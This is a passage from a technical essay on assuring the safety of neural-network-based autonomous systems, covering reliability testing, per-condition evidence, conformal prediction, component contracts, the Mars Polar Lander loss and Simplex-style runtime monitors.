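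Another source of confidence is evidence that the software contains no faults. In a newsletter article, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that careful design and formal proof are better evidence for a "probability of perfection" than for any particular failure rate. Someone who is 90% sure that a program is perfect can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail. No feasible amount of testing could justify that confidence on its own. But this approach suits a short shutdown program much better than a perception network, which will almost certainly misread some images.

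A third approach is to measure the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' miss rates at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a single black box would take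 about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray blinds two of the sensors at once. The system then fails at least nine times as often as calculated, yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. Butler and Finelli made the same objection about backup programs written by separate teams. To show that two programs hardly ever fail together, testers have to measure how often they do, which is as hard as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Independence is more plausible for a camera and a radar, which work on different physical principles,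 but it is still an assumption that the tests can't confirm.

Designers can also avoid needing such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants that would bar anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and any further reduction in risk has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

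None of these replies makes one-in-a-billion claims testable for a network that drives or flies. But the limit isn't the same for every system. Littlewood and Strigini complain that other writers wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt is now often whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can measure it, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

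### Bright and dark taxiways

Even a large and accurate set of measurements can mislead if it mixes different conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues divided TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones. The network put the plane's heading in the correct zone in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

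The kinds of error also differed between bright and dark images. When the plane was in the middle and pointing straight ahead, the network usually recognised this in bright images. In dark images, it more often placed the plane in the middle but pointing to one side (621 images) than straight ahead (499). The controller may then turn a plane that was already on course.

To find out how these errors affect a moving plane, Watson and colleagues divided the taxiway into five zones and the heading into three, giving 15 states. Like Păsăreanu and colleagues, they used the network's measured error rates as probabilities in a model of the controller and the plane, but with separate rates for bright and dark images. They calculated the chance that the plane exceeds its limits on position or heading within two periods of 20 steps each.

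The table gives the worst case for three starting conditions. Each condition must hold with at least 90% probability, and the plane may otherwise start in whatever state is most dangerous.

| Light in the two periods | Centred and straight | Near the centre, any heading | Far right, any heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
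| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For a plane that starts centred and straight, the pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the true figure in steady bright light and a little over half the true figure in the dark. It is therefore too pessimistic for an airport that uses the system only by day and too optimistic for one that uses it at night. The pooled model in effect picks bright or dark light at random at every step, in proportion to the number of bright and dark images in the collection. On a real taxiway the light usually stays the same for a while, so a plane in the dark gets many bad estimates in a row.

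The contrast is even greater if the plane is certain to start in the right place. Going by the table, it then fails in at most about 1% of bright runs and at least 50% of dark ones. Most of the 0.030 comes from the one run in ten that may start badly.

A period of darkness followed by bright light is more dangerous than the reverse, probably because a badly placed plane that starts in bright light can recover before darkness falls.

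#### Longer runs

Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for runs of any length. Suppose that, from a certain starting condition, the chance of failure in one period is at most e. Suppose also that the same condition holds again at the end of the period if the plane hasn't failed. Each period then leaves at least a 1 − e chance of survival, and the chance of failure over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − e)^k

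For bright periods, at least one starting condition works with e = 0.01, and the bound is about 10% after ten periods. For bright and dark periods in any order, the smallest reported e is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five periods.

The rule fails if the starting condition doesn't hold again after each period. A plane might begin every run in the middle but finish most of them near the edge, which would make the next period more dangerous than the first. Watson and colleagues use a solver to check for this. The bound can also be much higher than the true risk, because it assumes the worst permitted start in every period.

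They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since the model is coarse. The model treats the measured rates as exact probabilities and assumes that an estimate depends only on the light and the plane's current state. This assumption fails if a patch of glare causes errors for several seconds. The comparison between bright and dark conditions is more reliable than any single number.

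### Keeping the evidence separate

A label could report each condition separately, but some conditions will have very few tests. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a contract that gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every combination of conditions, such as rain at night. They tried it on a network that finds people and vehicles in street scenes, using driving images marked with the weather and time of day.

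Each person in an image counts as one test. If the network finds r people and misses s, the estimated chance of finding the next one is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
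| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate is almost the same as the estimate for clear days and gives no information about performance in fog. Herd and colleagues also calculate an overall estimate by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. This estimate is again 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled estimate, because it accounts for the small amount of data in some situations and for the uncertainty in the estimated frequencies.

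The paper treats fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a case for more testing, but its data already support the conclusion that the network finds a smaller share of people in these conditions than on clear days. It found 5 of 22, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate, about 8% to 45%, is well below the clear-day rate. The interval assumes 22 independent tests, but several of these people may have been in the same image.

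The method can also use data from cars on the road, where the software may not identify the conditions with certainty. If the software estimates an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Mistakes about the weather are most harmful where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog at dawn, even a small share of mislabelled results visibly raised the estimate for fog.

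Adding conditions soon spreads the test data thin. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and most would have no tests. The estimates also give a missed pedestrian in the distance the same weight as one missed directly in front of the car, and they don't cover conditions nobody thought to list.

### Separating doubt about the model from doubt about the new setting

A developer may have good data from one airport and want to use the system at another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep three kinds of doubt apart in such a case:

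1. The model may be wrong about the original setting, because the data are limited. Instead of a single probability for each possible estimate, the model has a range wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen confidence.
2. The system may fail even if the model is right. A program looks for the most dangerous probabilities within the ranges and calculates a minimum chance of success.
3. The new setting may not fit the model. From a sample of new data, the method calculates how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old ranges.

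The final statement has two numbers, for example "with 70% confidence that the model fits the new setting, the chance of success is at least 69%". If the chance of success is low, a better network or controller is needed, while if confidence in the fit is low, more data from the new setting or a new model is needed.

The first kind of doubt involves a trade-off. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the true probabilities of both settings, but they also contain more dangerous ones, so the minimum chance of success falls.

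Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target using noisy estimates of its position. In the original setting, the vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 runs, and confidence in the model's fit was between 65% and 78% in four repetitions. They then added a constant error to the estimates. With an error of 2.45 units or more, the success rate fell to about 50% or lower, and the confidence fell to zero.

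The separation is clear, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they couldn't say for certain whether the model still applied. An engineer would most need help with those errors, since a vehicle that fails half the time is easy to notice.

The experiments also don't match the theorem. The method calculates a separate confidence for each position of the vehicle. The theorem uses the lowest value, but the experiments use the median because positions with little data made the lowest value unreliable. With the median, the model could fit badly in almost half the positions, including the most dangerous ones.

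### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin of error to each estimate without any model of the network. Suppose a developer runs the distance network on 999 images with known distances and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th error is 0.6 metres, the software reports every new estimate as "plus or minus 0.6 metres". The true distance falls within this margin at least 90% of the time.

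If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds regardless of how the network works or how accurate it is, though a poor network gets a wide margin.

The 90% is an average over all images, so it can hide the same problem as TaxiNet's pooled data. If eight images in nine are bright, the margin could hold for 95% of bright images and only 50% of dark ones, and still average 90%. Developers can calculate separate margins for bright and dark images if they have enough of each.

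In a closed loop, the new images may not come from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose a developer calculates TaxiNet's margin from pictures taken while a human pilot kept the plane near the centre line. Once the network steers, an error can carry the plane towards the edge, where the camera sees views that were rare in the original pictures. The network's errors may be larger there, which can carry the plane further still. The 90% guarantee no longer applies, even if the taxiway, weather and network are unchanged.

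One solution is to treat a whole run as a single example. The developer lets the complete system steer through 999 separate runs, records the largest error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The 900th error is a margin that holds throughout a new run with 90% probability, provided that the run starts in similar conditions and uses the same controller. This method requires 999 runs instead of 999 pictures, and the developer has to collect new runs if the controller changes.

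## Combining the contracts of several components

A proof or a set of tests usually supports the contract of a single network. Most systems contain several components, often from different makers, and their designers need a contract for the whole system. They can often calculate it from the contracts of the components.

Suppose an amplifier feeds a motor driver:

- The amplifier accepts an input voltage u with |u| up to 10 V, and returns a voltage v with |v| at most 2|u|.
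- The motor driver accepts |v| up to 15 V, and turns a motor at no more than 100 revolutions per minute (rpm) per volt.

With a 10 V input, the amplifier may output 20 V, which is more than the driver accepts. The pair can therefore accept only |u| up to 7.5 V, which limits the motor to 1,500 rpm. Neither data sheet lists this 7.5 V limit. A particular amplifier may output only 1.5 times its input, which would make 10 V safe, but the designer can't rely on this because the next one from the same maker may output twice its input.

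### The general rule

Let the amplifier's contract be (A1, G1) and the driver's (A2, G2). The pair's guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. Its assumption should be the least demanding condition that makes both A1 and A2 true, provided that both components keep their contracts. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give the standard formula:

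- **Assumption:** (A1 and A2) or (A1 and not G1) or (A2 and not G2)
- **Guarantee:** (G1 or not A1) and (G2 or not A2)

The last two terms of the assumption cover the cases in which a component breaks its contract. The component's maker remains responsible for the fault, so these cases place no demand on the user of the pair.

The user controls only u, so the assumption has to hold for every v that could occur. If u is 8 V, v could be 16 V, which violates A2. If u is 12 V, the amplifier's contract no longer applies and v could be anything. Eliminating v in this way leaves the assumption |u| ≤ 7.5.

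Eliminating the internal quantities is much harder when contracts describe behaviour over time. Narter and colleagues extended Pacti, an open-source program for calculating with contracts, to handle many such cases. In their example, an emergency-braking system, a supervisor chooses a speed and a vehicle follows it. When the nearest obstacle is more than 15 metres away, the supervisor treats conditions as clear and may command a speed that would cover as little as a tenth of that distance each second. At 16 metres, it could therefore command 1.6 metres per second, but the vehicle in its moving mode accepts only commands of at least 2 metres per second.

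Pacti found the mismatch and added an assumption that neither contract contains, that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away in clear conditions. Since everything beyond 15 metres counts as clear, the distance must never be between 15 and 20 metres. This is a severe restriction because, at the speeds in the paper, a car 20 metres from a parked obstacle will be 15.5 to 18.5 metres from it a second later, and no car approaching from further away can cross the gap in one step. Most of the numbers are illustrative, but the designer of a real car would have to change one of the components, for example by making the vehicle accept commands down to 1.5 metres per second.

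### Replacing a part or specifying a missing one

One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Formally, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A holds whenever A′ does, and every component that satisfies (A, G) also satisfies (A′, G′). A designer can then replace a component that satisfies (A′, G′) with one that satisfies (A, G) without rechecking the rest of the system, at least for the properties the contracts cover.

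A motor driver that accepts 20 V and still turns the motor at no more than 100 rpm per volt refines the old one. A driver that accepts only 12 V does not, even if it controls the speed more precisely, because the pair could then accept only 6 V. Likewise, a perception network with an error of at most 0.5 metres in daylight does not refine one with an error of at most 1 metre by day and night, even though it is more accurate, because its contract assumes daylight.

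The *quotient* is the least demanding contract for a missing part. Suppose the machine has to accept |u| up to 10 V and keep the motor at or below 1,200 rpm, and the designer has already bought the motor driver. At 100 rpm per volt, v must not exceed 12 V, which is within the driver's 15 V limit. The designer can therefore order any amplifier that outputs at most 12 V for every input up to 10 V.

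In general, let (A, G) be the contract for the whole system and (A2, G2) the contract of the existing part. The quotient is:

- **Assumption:** A and (G2 or not A2)
- **Guarantee:** (A2 and G) or (not A) or (A2 and not G2)

The missing part may assume that the system's assumption holds and that the existing part meets its contract. It must ensure that the existing part's assumption and the system's guarantee hold. A part completes the system exactly when its contract refines the quotient. The weakest assumption for TaxiNet serves the same purpose, but Păsăreanu and colleagues computed it from a model of the controller and the plane, whereas the quotient can be computed from the contracts alone.

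Narter and colleagues also computed a quotient for the braking system, treating the supervisor as the missing part. The vehicle follows each command to within 0.5 metres per second, and it must still be at least 1 metre from the obstacle after one second. If the obstacle is d metres away, the supervisor may therefore command at most d − 1.5 metres per second. At 5 metres, the limit is 3.5 metres per second, so the vehicle travels at most 4 metres per second and is still at least 1 metre away after one second.

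Even a supervisor that never moved the car would satisfy this limit, so the target contract also requires progress. The quotient therefore requires the supervisor to repeatedly command a speed of at least 2 metres per second in clear conditions.

Pacti took less than a second for both calculations. However, the requirements it computes for contracts over time can be stricter than necessary. On random test problems, the requirements it generated were never wrong, but they were the least demanding ones possible in only 35% of the non-trivial cases.

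### Components that rely on each other

Each component in a chain relies only on those before it, but two components in a loop can rely on each other, so an argument that looks sound may be circular and prove nothing.

Suppose two robots work on opposite sides of a line. Each robot's contract is to stay on its side as long as the other stays on its own. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that both robots stay on their sides. If both cross at the same moment, both assumptions are false, so neither robot has broken its contract.

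A delay repairs the argument. Let each contract say that if the other robot has stayed on its side up to step t, this one stays on its own side up to step t + 1. If both start on the correct side, induction shows that they stay there:

1. At step 0, both robots are on their own sides.
2. If both have stayed there up to step t, both assumptions hold, so both robots stay there up to step t + 1.

Neither robot can cross first, and they can't cross together, because each would be crossing while the other's record was still clean.

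A taxiing plane has a loop of this kind. Its network may give accurate estimates only near the centre line, and its controller keeps the plane near the line only if the estimates are accurate. The argument works because a picture taken now affects only the plane's later positions. The plane must also start near the line, and the estimation error must be small enough for the controller to keep it there. The car in a crosswind met the equivalent condition until its sensor got slightly worse.

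In continuous time there is no next step, so a condition that holds at the start may not keep holding. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and each grows at a rate equal to the square root of the other. As long as either stays at 0, so does the other. But both can also equal t²/4 at time t, because each then grows at a rate of t/2, which is the square root of t²/4.

*A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) excludes such cases by requiring that a small change in the system's state alter its rates of change by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The square root violates this condition at 0, where its slope is infinite. The paper's program adjusts the contracts of neighbouring components until each guarantee satisfies the assumption that depends on it. The proof that this search ends, and finds a solution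 if there is one, covers only systems that have no loops or whose components are identical, and it requires further technical conditions.

#### Induction over stretches of track

A step of an induction can last much longer than one sensor reading. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated racing car that measures its distance to the walls with 1,081 laser rays. They divided tracks into five types of segment (straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right) and trained a separate network to drive each type.

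Five proofs, one for each type of track segment, show that a car starting anywhere in an entry region reaches an exit region without hitting a wall. Further proofs cover the 25 connections between segments, showing that the exit region of each type leads safely into the entry region of every type, including its own. Together, these results cover every track built from such segments, including about 95 trillion tracks with 20 segments.

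The car also needs another network to recognise which type of segment comes next. This network can be wrong, for instance when a corner is still out of range. Ivanov and colleagues' segment proofs cover the complete controller, including moments when it uses the wrong driving network, so they don't assume that the segment is recognised correctly.

### Adding up the chances of failure

A component's output can break the guarantee G because the assumption A failed, or because the component failed while A held. Therefore

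P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails) + P(G fails while A holds)

The example distance network's error exceeds 1 metre on at most 0.1% of images in its operating range. If 2% of the images in use fall outside that range, such as images taken in fog or tunnels, the error may exceed 1 metre on up to 2.1% of all images. A network ten times as reliable inside the range would lower this only to 2.01%.

The same reasoning extends to a chain in which each guarantee supplies the next assumption. On any trip that goes wrong, something must go wrong first. Either the outside conditions break the first assumption, or a component breaks its guarantee while its own assumption still holds. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum of these chances. For a braking system with five components, the sum might look like this (the figures are invented):

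| What goes wrong first | Chance per 10,000 trips |
| --- | --- |
| Conditions leave the operating range | 40 |
| Camera | 1 |
| Perception network | 50 |
| Tracking software | 5 |
| Controller | 1 |
| Brakes | 3 |
| **Upper limit for the whole system** | **100** |

The sum is valid whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, multiplying the chances of success would give 99.7 failures in 10,000 trips instead of 100, so assuming independence would barely lower the total. The table also shows where to spend money, since halving the network's failures would remove 25 failures, while perfect brakes would remove 3.

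#### Shared causes

For backups, the designer instead multiplies the failure rates, as with BMW's three sensors. Suppose a car has five pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 1% of pedestrians, and brakes if any of them detects someone. If the detectors fail independently, the probability that all five miss the same person is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

Now suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is in fog so thick that no detector works. Fog accounts for only a tenth of each detector's misses, so people testing the detectors separately could easily overlook it. Yet the five together miss at least one pedestrian in 1,000, which is ten million times the calculated rate. Without an assumption about how often the detectors miss the same pedestrian, the designer can claim only that the five together miss no more than 1% of pedestrians, the rate for the best detector alone.

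A better calculation lists the shared cause separately:

P(all miss) ≤ P(fog) + P(all miss without fog)

If the detectors are independent in clear air, this is 1 in 1,000 plus about 6 in 100 billion. Keeping the car out of fog would noticeably reduce this total, while adding more detectors would not.

The accuracy of the second term still depends on how thorough the search for other shared causes is. For example, five networks of different designs could all have been trained on images with few or no people in wheelchairs.

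### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Engineers rarely have the same type of evidence for every part. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that combines contracts based on simulation tests, proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean, and assumptions the user enters, such as a manufacturer's specification. The program also prints the complete argument, with the evidence for each step.

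If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p1 and p2, the program calculates that both hold with a probability of at least p1 + p2 − 1. This restates the sum rule in terms of success. The program multiplies the confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%. Multiplying them requires independent evidence, but here too the assumption matters little, because subtracting 0.1% twice from 100% gives almost the same answer without requiring independence.

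Their main case study is a simulated car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. The simulated car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with learned software, and uses the median of the three distances they measure. The radar's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee.

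When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever value the camera gives, because it can't fall outside the range of the two good readings. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the radar gives 20.05 and the laser 19.95. If the camera gives 3, the median is 19.95, and if it gives 500, the median is 20.05. Both conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes, and the proof covers those scenes without tests. The program can then use its whole test budget on the other 65%.

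The table shows the results after eight hours of simulation. Each figure is the lowest success rate the evidence supports.

| | Testing all conditions | Proof for 35%, tests for 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate distance | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Brakes work as specified (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

With the proof, the program needed only 15 minutes to reach a better result than eight hours of testing had given without it.

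The program's output shows that the left-hand column also comes from a combined argument, in which the tests cover only the accuracy of the distance. Vin and colleagues describe the comparison as one with whole-system testing, but testing the whole car might give a higher figure than either column, because many distance errors above 0.1 metres would not bring the car too close.

The test counts are also hard to reconcile. When the tests covered all conditions, the distance was wrong in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. If none of these failures occurred in the 35% that the proof covers, the failure rate in the other 65% should be about 9%. Tests of that 65% found only 197 failures in 3,643 runs, or 5.4%, and chance can hardly explain the difference. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes break the guarantee that the proof assumes, in which case the better result would depend on a false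 assumption.

A second case study, on a drone that flies along a wall in wind, allows a cleaner comparison because the baseline tests the whole drone. The drone passed all 1,752 simulated flights, which supports a success rate of at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. With assumed contracts for the sensors and the drone's response to commands, a proof covered 53% of conditions. The program could then count 1,980 flights as successes without simulating them. Adding these to 1,738 simulated flights raised the lower bound on the success rate to 99.81%, about the same gain as doubling the number of tests.

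The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, while people took a long time to write the proofs for the car. The program generates the theorems from the contracts, and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the agent can't produce a false theorem.

Neither study included a neural network. Vin and colleagues simulated each sensor by adding errors to the true value, and left differences between simulation and reality to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists combining different types of evidence as a research challenge.

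### Accidents in which every part meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that new technology is changing how accidents happen and that engineers need a new way to explain them. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". Such accidents result from the design of the system and the interaction of its parts, so making every component more reliable does not prevent them. On this view, safety is an *emergent* property, one that belongs to the whole system in its surroundings and not to any component.

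Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts with constraints on the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014), a summary of her book on the subject, gives the example of the Bhopal chemical plant, where water must never come into contact with the toxic chemical MIC. Engineers then work out how the equipment, software and organisation can enforce each constraint.

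#### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the official investigation report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the probable cause. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

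1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs unfolded. In tests, this movement usually made the sensors falsely signal touchdown for 5 to 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as touchdown. It stored this result and never cleared it.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck in the "touchdown" position. The false signal had ended long before, so the sensors passed.
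4. The software then began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored result and stopped the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The lander sent no data during the descent, so nobody can confirm this. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the investigators found compelling evidence for it but could not rule out other causes. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice under Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one false signal lasted long enough to stop the engines.

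The report largely supports Leveson's description. The false signals were normal for these sensors, and some of the engineers knew about them. The software followed its own specification by acting on two consecutive readings from a sensor that had passed the check, but it violated the system's specification, which prohibited any use of the sensor data above 12 metres, later changed to 40. Somebody left out this prohibition when copying the requirements into the software specification. Another requirement was for the software to start reading the sensors early, to keep the computer's workload constant.

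The project also missed several chances to notice the problem. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, a team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that nobody repeated a full test of the legs after correcting the test's wiring.

#### Was it only an unstated assumption?

A defender of contracts can reply that the software relied on an unwritten assumption that a sensor signals touchdown twice in a row only on the ground. An accurate label for the sensor would have mentioned false signals of up to 33 milliseconds when the legs unfold. Anyone who compared that duration with the 10 milliseconds between readings would have seen the conflict. A refinement check could also have caught the missing sentence, because the software's requirements no longer implied those of the system. The gap between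 15 and 20 metres in the braking example shows that such a check can also reveal an interaction nobody had thought of.

This reply is convincing for Mars Polar Lander, where someone had already measured the false signals. But a calculation can only use what the contracts contain. If nobody had tested the legs, the sensor's contract would probably have guaranteed no false signals, and the combined contract would have looked safe.

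The reply is also too easy to make after an accident, because someone can always name an assumption that would have prevented it. Before the accident, the list of possible assumptions is endless. JPL mentions, for instance, that other magnets nearby could affect these sensors, and that their circuit had no filter against electrical interference. An engineer can't use the rules of composition to decide which of these assumptions to write down.

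Engineers can use Leveson's method to look for them. They can start with a constraint such as "the engines must not stop before touchdown" and ask what could make the software stop the engines too early. They can then record the answers in contracts, so that a program can check them whenever a part changes. Her objection is therefore strong against a safety argument that considers only the components, but much weaker against contracts that engineers derive from an analysis of the whole system.

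Neural networks make the search harder. An engineer on the lander project probably knew about the false signals and could have warned the programmers, but there may be nobody who knows that a network relies on snow to recognise bears.

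## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A network's outputs look the same inside and outside its operating range, so a label stating that range can't protect a system in use by itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) calls confident but wrong outputs "silent failures" because they cause no crash or error code that other software could react to.

A *monitor* is a simple program that checks during operation whether an assumption or guarantee still holds. It can check three things:

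- **The network's inputs:** for example, whether a rain sensor is dry, or whether an image is about as bright as the test images were.
- **Its outputs:** for example, whether a pedestrian who was 15 metres ahead in one image is missing from the next.
- **The state of the whole system:** for example, whether the car still has room to stop, whatever the network's outputs are.

An input monitor can act early, but it may reject many images that the network would have handled correctly. A monitor on the system's state ignores harmless errors but has less time to react.

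### The Simplex design

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, is based on monitoring the state. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have used the idea in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small physical example, a pole that has to stay upright on the end of a rotating arm. It works as follows:

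1. An untrusted controller, here a neural network with 769 adjustable numbers, receives the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole and proposes a motor voltage.
2. A trusted controller calculates its own voltage with a simple formula.
3. Before using the system, the engineers estimate the states from which the trusted controller can still bring the pole upright. They express this as an index, which is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the estimated region.
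4. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculates the index. If it reaches 1, or if the network's output is late, the trusted controller takes over.
5. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1. With a single threshold for both changes, the system might switch back and forth constantly.

The network runs in a separate virtual machine with no direct access to the motor, so a crash or a cyberattack there shouldn't disable the monitor. In one demonstration, someone pushed the pole, and the network's reaction made the pole less stable. The monitor switched to the trusted controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

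The switch must act while recovery is still possible. Checking only the current state doesn't guarantee this, because one bad command could carry the pole from inside the region to a state beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues explain that the monitor should therefore predict the next state, but they left this out to save computing time. They relied on their estimated region being much smaller than the real one, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated states along the region's edge, with the model's values varied by 5%, and the trusted controller recovered from all of them. These results are good evidence that the switch acts in time on this one pendulum, but they don't prove it.

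### Placing the switching point

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the switching point is the distance the car travels before the brakes respond plus the distance it needs to stop:

gap = v × t + v² / (2 × b)

Here v is the speed, t the total delay and b the deceleration. If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to respond, t is 0.6 seconds. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) takes a rough average deceleration of 4.6 m/s² from the literature, and this example uses that value for b. At 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, the car travels 15 metres during the delay and 68 while braking, so the monitor has to switch at 83 metres.

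But the untrusted controller may be accelerating the car when the monitor intervenes. If the car gains speed at 3 m/s² until the brakes respond, it starts braking at 26.8 m/s and needs 94 metres in total to stop.

| Speed | Switching point at steady speed | Switching point if the car is accelerating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 29 m | 36 m |
| 90 km/h | 83 m | 94 m |
| 130 km/h | 163 m | 178 m |

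The example distance network covers speeds up to 130 km/h but distances only up to 80 metres. A car that has to stop for stationary vehicles could therefore drive no faster than about 82 km/h with this network, even if every estimate were perfect.

A 94-metre rule would make the car brake all the time in traffic. If the vehicle ahead is also moving at 90 km/h and can brake no harder than 4.6 m/s², a gap of 26 metres is enough. If it can brake at 8 m/s², the car needs 55 metres. The switching point depends on an assumption about how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, which fails if that vehicle hits a wall and stops immediately.

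### Trusting the fallback and the distance

The Simplex design needs a fallback that can take over safely in every state in which the monitor might switch to it. For an aircraft in the air, the fallback must be able to keep the aircraft flying.

The monitor also needs a reliable estimate of the state. Suppose the obstacle is 70 metres away and the distance network reports 110. If the monitor uses the same figure, it will not switch, although the car passed the switching point 24 metres ago. The network's error then affects both the controller and the monitor that should protect against it.

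*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a second source of information. It examines four fatal collisions of vehicles under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an obstacle in its path. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

The safety layer detects obstacles without classifying them. To avoid a collision, a car only needs to know which areas are occupied, whether by a lorry or a pedestrian. An ordinary geometric program can do this simpler task by grouping lidar measurements into obstacles, and engineers can analyse when that program works. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the program finds, and a collision is possible, the safety layer intervenes.

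The analysis produces a contract for the lidar program. In a simplified version, the program always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ a × x + b, where a and b depend on the lidar. If a is 0.002 and b is 0.02 metres, the program detects every obstacle at least 10 centimetres high within 40 metres. With the delay, acceleration and brakes from the example above, the car could safely drive at up to about 54 km/h.

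Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by deliberately making the main system miss obstacles. The guarantee still depends on conditions that someone must check, such as the minimum height of obstacles. Because the lidar program doesn't classify objects, it might also make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors instead try to detect inputs that are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the network's training data. A simple detector measures a few properties of each image, such as its brightness and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. A detector that rejects the top and bottom 1% of values for each of four independent properties will also reject about 8% of ordinary images.

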